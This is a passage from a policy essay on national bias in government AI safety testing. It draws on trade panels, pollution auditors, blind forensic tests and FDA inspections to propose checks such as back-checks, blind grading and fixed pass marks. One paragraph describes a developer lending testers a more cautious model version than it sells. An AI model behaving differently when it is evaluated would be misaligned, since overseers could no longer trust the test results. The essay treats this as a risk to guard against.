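The panels may have been correcting an American bias that the courts tolerated, which the findings on zeroing and missing information make plausible, or they may have been biased themselves. Colares and Bohn prefer the second explanation, partly because the panels deferred to Canadian agencies when those agencies ruled against American companies. They suggest that the Canadian government cared more about the panels and chose its members accordingly. Both authors had represented American industries in trade cases, so they had an interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't change their counts. Unlike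 a budget forecast, a dumping margin can't be checked against a later outcome to see who was right.

The panels changed individual cases more than the department's habits. Blonigen found that most of their rulings depended on details specific to each case. The WTO's 1995 rules went further and reduced the typical American margin by about 20 percentage points, but within five years the department had used its discretionary methods to add back almost 18.

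The WTO's appeal judges also ruled against zeroing in at least 20 disputes, according to *United States* (Prusa and Rubini, 2013). The EU had used the method too, but stopped soon after it lost. The United States stopped using it in new investigations in 2007 but kept it in the yearly reviews that set the final duty. It also left older margins in place until a country had won a separate ruling on each. When South Korea complained in 2009, the American government didn't contest the claim, but it took two years to recalculate the duties and then refused to refund deposits that companies had already paid.

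The United States agreed in 2012 to stop zeroing in most reviews too. Kim and Roh (2022) found in *US Anti-Dumping Practices Evolving against Market Economies* that the Commerce Department has since developed subtler ways of raising margins. An outside body can also correct a powerful government only while that government lets it work. The United States had long objected to the rulings of the WTO's appeal body on zeroing and other subjects, and it blocked the appointment of judges until the body could no longer hear new cases in December 2019.

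### What allies can correct in each other's AI tests

The nearest equivalent in AI is joint testing by friendly governments. Britain has fewer AI companies of its own to protect, so it should be better placed to notice a danger in an American model that an American tester would prefer to play down. CAISI could do the same for a British developer. The ECB's experience suggests that mixed teams would also help, provided the home country doesn't supply most of the staff. But Britain depends on American companies for access to their models, which limits how far anyone should rely on its judgment.

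Allies are much worse at correcting each other's severity toward a rival. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, neither government had a stake in the Chinese company behind it, and both regarded China as a security concern. Their finding that the model was well behind the best American ones at hacking may be right, but the second government's signature on the report adds less credibility than a neutral government's would have.

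Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose that a tester calls a dangerous Chinese model dangerous 90 per cent of the time, but also does so with a harmless one 20 per cent of the time. A harsh report then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 90/20, or 4.5. If two testers make their mistakes independently, two harsh reports multiply the odds by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. If the second tester shares all of the first one's prejudices and methods, its report adds nothing. For a reader who began with even odds:

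| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| One harsh report | 82% |
| Two harsh reports, mistakes fully shared | 82% |
| Two harsh reports, mistakes independent | 95% |

Real allies fall somewhere in between. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they test separately, use different benchmarks, and record their results before comparing them. Joint testing saves money and lets them learn from each other, but it makes shared mistakes more likely.

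Agreement is more informative when it goes against the testers' interests. If Britain and the United States both reported that a Chinese model had strong safeguards, a shared dislike of China couldn't explain their agreement. Bias toward domestic models also couldn't explain why the Chinese researchers in Beijing rank Claude as the safest model.

### A tester both sides could accept

A neutral tester would need staff who can get a model to perform at its best, enough computing power, secure premises, freedom to publish, and independence from both the American and Chinese governments. No existing body clearly meets all of these conditions. Japan has a capable institute that has tested a Chinese model, but Japan is an American ally and a rival of China. Singapore has an AI safety institute and good relations with both the United States and China, but the institute belongs to an international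 network that the United States helped to found in 2024 without China, so the Chinese government might not see it as neutral.

A small country would also have reason to fear offending either power, so it might be lenient toward both. Such leniency would be a serious fault in a body deciding whether a model was safe to release. It would matter less in a comparison of American and Chinese models, because equal leniency wouldn't change which looked worse.

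WADA's experience with China shows that an international body doesn't automatically win trust. In 2021 it accepted the Chinese authorities' explanation that 23 swimmers had tested positive for a banned heart drug because of contaminated food. When journalists revealed this in 2024, the head of the US Anti-Doping Agency accused WADA of a cover-up. A Swiss prosecutor appointed by WADA found no favouritism, but the American government still withheld its yearly contribution. A neutral AI tester could expect similar treatment from the American or Chinese government if it cleared a model from the other country.

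A jointly appointed panel might be easier to agree on than a neutral country. The United States and China could each name two laboratories and draw lots for a fifth from a list of third countries. As the trade panels show, each side may appoint loyal members. Having every laboratory run the same tests and publish its own scores, with no joint verdict, would help. If the American laboratories consistently scored Chinese models lower than the Chinese laboratories did, readers could see the size of the disagreement and compare both sets of scores with the fifth laboratory's.

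Access would limit what such a panel could test. The American government is unlikely to let Chinese researchers examine an unreleased model that can break into computer networks, and MiniMax has already restricted its M4 model's most dangerous abilities to institutions in China. The panel could test open-weight models without either government sharing secrets. It could start by comparing an American open-weight model, such as Gemma 4, with a Chinese one, such as GLM-5.3, a comparison missing from CAISI's safeguard tests of July 2026.

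## Changing how testers are chosen, paid and rechecked

No neutral international tester exists yet, and only Congress could give CAISI much legal independence. Easier reforms leave the tester in its current institution and change who chooses it, who pays it, what it knows about the product, or how often someone repeats its work. The best evidence for them comes from a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India.

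### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the factory three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting violations and may attract new ones by being known for leniency.

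The court had tried to prevent this. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban any auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

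Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for the new system, leaving the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
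2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within two weeks. These *back-checks* were unannounced, though auditors knew how likely they were.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

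Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the factory wasn't paying them. Better incentives therefore made existing auditors more honest, so the regulator didn't have to find new ones.

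The false readings also clustered just below the limit. For soot and dust, auditors under the old system reported 73 per cent of factories at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. An outsider could look for the same pattern in AI tests, since a cluster of scores just below a danger threshold would be suspicious. But this would require many scores, and CAISI has published few.

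About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 per cent of these factories. CAISI can't punish anyone, so a more honest report might not make a developer fix its model.

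### Why nobody knows which change worked

Every factory in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have taken as many as 16 groups, with only about 30 factories in each. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year, but it doesn't come from random assignment.

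They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. An auditor who wasn't randomly assigned and expected to be hired again would still want a reputation for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of measuring pollution would still be tempted to make up the numbers. A government that copied only the cheapest change might get much less than an 80 per cent improvement.

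The Gujarat experiment applies most directly to private AI auditors, whom developers choose and pay. CAISI gets no fee from OpenAI, and its incentives to be lenient are political pressure and the need for access to models. Nobody in Gujarat wanted auditors to exaggerate pollution, so the experiment doesn't show whether these changes would reduce severity toward foreign companies.

Back-checks are the easiest of the four changes for a government tester to copy, because they don't require a choice of auditors. If someone repeats a random one in five of a tester's measurements, a tester with three false measurements has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of escaping detection. With ten, the chance falls to 11 per cent. CAISI has published only six evaluations since June 2025, so rechecking a fifth of its reports would mean repeating about one. Rechecking a fifth of the measurements in every report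 would make it harder for CAISI to predict which parts would go unchecked.

### Disguised samples in a forensic laboratory

Another way to check testers is to give them a sample whose correct result someone else already knows. Forensic laboratories must take such tests regularly, but their analysts usually know they are being tested and may be more careful as a result. In a 1977 American study, laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as ordinary evidence than on samples they knew were tests.

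The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mostly serves the city's police, began using disguised samples in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff outside the laboratory sections invented suspects, bought blood with a known alcohol content and submitted the samples under real officers' names. By the end of 2018 they had submitted 973 samples, and analysts had finished 901. In 40 of those 901 cases, firearms examiners knew they were giving a blind second opinion. The table covers the other 861.

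| Type of evidence | Samples completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprints | 141 | 4 (3%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, phones, audio and video | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 861 | 51 (6%) |

Small details revealed some of the tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began writing with their other hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gave analysts a Starbucks gift card for each test they spotted, and used their explanations of how they spotted it to make more convincing tests. It estimates that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff, which would be a lot for CAISI.

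The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. But it doesn't know whether the programme made its analysts more accurate, because it had no comparison group. A tester can also avoid errors by refusing to reach a conclusion. *Blind testing in firearms*, which covers the Houston programme until June 2021, reports that examiners made no wrong identifications or eliminations, but answered "inconclusive" in about 40 per cent of the comparisons that had a definite answer. An AI tester could be lenient toward domestic models in the same way, by finding the evidence about them inconclusive more often.

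CAISI's superiors could run a similar test by retraining a little-known American open-weight model to say that a Chinese company made it, then asking CAISI to evaluate both versions. If CAISI found the "Chinese" version more dangerous, and the retraining hadn't changed the model's behaviour in other ways, the result would be direct evidence of severity toward rivals' models. Fooling the staff would be hard, because they could compare the two sets of weights and would wonder why they had never heard of the company.

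### Foreign drug factories and advance notice

American drug inspections were less strict for foreign factories than for domestic ones, the opposite of what might be expected from a government that wants its own companies to succeed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in December 2019 that the drug regulator, the FDA, almost always visited American factories without warning but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, which is enough time to clean a factory or rewrite its records. The FDA also generally relied on foreign factories to provide the interpreter.

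FDA inspectors needed visas and interpreters, and wanted to be sure that a foreign factory would be open before they flew to it (Pharmaceutical Online, 2025). These practical problems were enough to give foreign companies an advantage, whether or not the FDA preferred them, and one would not have predicted that advantage from the agency's political incentives.

In January 2014 the FDA began a trial of surprise inspections in India. Newsweek (2019) reports that staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking inspection plans to companies, so the FDA official Atul Agrawal took over all communications and arranged inspectors' travel through the US embassy. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the rate of the most serious findings rose by almost 60 per cent, which would raise a rate of 10 per cent to almost 16 per cent.

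Eban's figure suggests that advance notice had hidden many problems, but it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat results because the FDA didn't choose factories for surprise visits at random, and it stopped the leaks at the same time. The agency ended the trial in 2015, although the trade article *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* describes it as a success.

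The FDA started a more careful trial in India and China in March 2022. It compares surprise visits, which give at most 72 hours' notice, to visits announced at least eight weeks ahead. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that the FDA planned about 250 of each, and that 94 of the 114 inspections it had begun in India by May 2024 were surprise visits. Pharma Manufacturing reported that the FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025. In May the FDA announced that it would make more surprise visits to foreign factories anyway, and complained that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard".

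CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without warning Z.ai, but an American developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model knows that a test is coming. The developer could lend a version that refuses more requests than the one it later sells. CAISI could check for this by repeating some of its questions after the release, using an ordinary paid account that doesn't reveal who is asking. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the public versions of American models' safeguards, but it didn't say whether the developers could tell that the questions came from CAISI.

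### A procedure for testing AI models

A state evaluator could combine these methods with a few others into one procedure that treats every model alike. CAISI has reported using some of the steps in its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2:

| Step | Reported by CAISI |
|---|---|
| Fix the benchmarks before testing | Yes, for V4 Pro |
| Fix the pass marks before testing | No |
| Give every model the same elicitation budget | Yes |
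| Have graders score answers without model names | No |
| Reproduce a score that the developer published | Yes |
| Send a random share of tests to a second tester | No |
| Publish the developer's reply | No |

CAISI may do more than it reports, but outsiders can only give it credit for what they can check.

Before future tests, CAISI could publish a *hash* of its benchmark tasks to prove that it chose them in advance, without revealing the private ones. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. An auditor whom CAISI later allowed to inspect the tasks could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had altered them.

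The plan should also state how many times CAISI will run each test. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a tester that runs the test five times and reports the lowest score will understate the model's ability by about 3.5 points on average.

A fixed pass mark would make it hard to apply a double standard. For example, any mark that rated Kimi K3 as dangerous for completing a network attack once would also have rated the best American models as dangerous, because they completed the same attack far more often. If the tester set a stricter mark for open-weight models, it would have to apply that mark to American open-weight models too.

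Testing every model with the same budget and software, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, can still favour some models. Testers should therefore let each developer propose a prompt before testing begins, much as CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics. They could also run each model with both a small and a large budget.

Trying to reproduce the developer's score can catch mistakes in how the tester installed a model. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory, because Z.ai seemed to offer the same version to its customers. Compression can make a model worse, so CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test.

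Both tests consist of self-contained questions, so they can't show whether CAISI's software let the model use tools properly over a long task. Chinese models did worst on long tasks such as PortBench. Reproducing one of Z.ai's own scores for programming with tools would be a better check.

A second tester should repeat some of CAISI's evaluations, chosen by lottery, because CAISI could otherwise send only the results it was sure about. Repeating one in five of the roughly 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 would have meant repeating about eight. The lottery should include unpublished results, because repeating only published reports would check for severity toward Chinese models but not for leniency toward American ones. Developers would have to agree to share unreleased models with the second tester, and some results would have to stay secret even if the government announced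 that the check had taken place.

CAISI could send each developer a draft of its report, allow two weeks for a reply and publish the reply with the report. The developer should have no power to change or delay the findings, and CAISI should be able to remove details that would help attackers. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 quotes some of Z.ai's claims and answers them, but it contains no response from Z.ai. For example, Z.ai placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, and CAISI responded that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In a reply, Z.ai might have blamed CAISI's software or budget for that result.

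### When graders can recognise the model

Hiding a model's name from graders matters only when they have to use judgment. A computer program scores PortBench the same way regardless of who made the model. In CAISI's safeguard tests, however, other AI models judge whether an answer fully complies with a harmful request. Blind grading would be most useful in these tests because political incentives also favour severity most consistently there.

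Deleting a model's name from an answer is easy, but the answer's content and style may still reveal its source. Experienced graders may recognise phrases a model often uses or the way it lays out a list. The Houston laboratory's staff could disguise their handwriting, but a tester that rewrote a model's answers to hide its style could remove the dangerous detail graders need to assess.

A tester can at least measure how badly blinding has failed, by asking graders to guess whether each answer came from an American or a Chinese model. Suppose that there are equal numbers of each, and that graders recognise a share *k* of the answers and toss a coin for the rest. They will be right with probability

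*k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

If graders guess correctly 90 per cent of the time, *k* is 80 per cent and the blinding has mostly failed, whereas if they guess correctly 55 per cent of the time, *k* is only 10 per cent. A blind retest with false labels works only on graders who don't recognise the model.

When AI models do the grading, the tester could use several from different countries and publish each one's grades. If an American and a Chinese grader agreed that GLM-5.2 had given dangerous instructions, national favouritism would be an unlikely explanation. The staff who install a model and search for jailbreaks will nearly always know which model it is, so blind grading can't stop them from trying harder to break a Chinese one. A fixed budget for the jailbreak search would help more.

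In AI testing, "blind" can also mean that the questions are kept secret from the models' developers. In 2026 NIST announced a programme, initially for image analysis, that tests volunteered models on such "blind data" in a closed environment. This secrecy doesn't hide a model's identity from the testers.

### A clearinghouse for private auditors

Private companies may soon do much of the testing. In September 2026 the White House published an accord that calls on large AI developers to use outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work. Her company, Schellman, sells AI assessments, so stricter qualifications could also keep out some of its competitors.

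Qualifications and disclosure would help buyers understand a report, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. The Gujarat auditors had qualifications and certificates, yet filed many false readings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by a voluntary fee from companies, that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to be independent, so Congress should have those agencies oversee private auditors instead. Tech Policy Press published a related plan in which an independent nonprofit would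 run a shared fund for assessors.

The clearinghouse would copy the two parts of the Gujarat experiment that separated auditors from their clients. An auditor who reported a serious flaw in an OpenAI model would not have to worry that OpenAI would hire someone else next time. But the proposal's four main recommendations don't include back-checks or accuracy pay. Without them, an auditor could still do careless work, or go easy on a developer in the hope of a later consulting contract. The clearinghouse could fix this by paying a second auditor to repeat some tests and giving more work to auditors whose results held up.

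The voluntary fee is a larger weakness. Audits were compulsory for the Gujarat factories in the experiment, although about 30 per cent of them failed to file a report in a typical year. By contrast, a developer that expected a bad result could refuse to join the clearinghouse, and a large one could threaten to leave and stop paying. Congress could prevent this by requiring every large developer to pay a fee based on its size.

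Political pressure could also return through the officials who ran the clearinghouse. If they chose which auditor to assign, they could send a lenient one to a favoured company. A public lottery would make this harder, but they could still withdraw accreditation from an auditor whose findings embarrassed the government. The lottery also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three or four firms could test the most advanced AI models, each would audit the same developers repeatedly.

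The proposal would do little about severity toward Chinese models. Chinese developers have no obvious reason to pay an American clearinghouse, and American auditors might want to please a government that distrusts China. Congress could also pay the clearinghouse to assign auditors to some Chinese open-weight models, with the same benchmarks and pass marks as for American models. This would provide a regular outside check on CAISI's results for those Chinese models.
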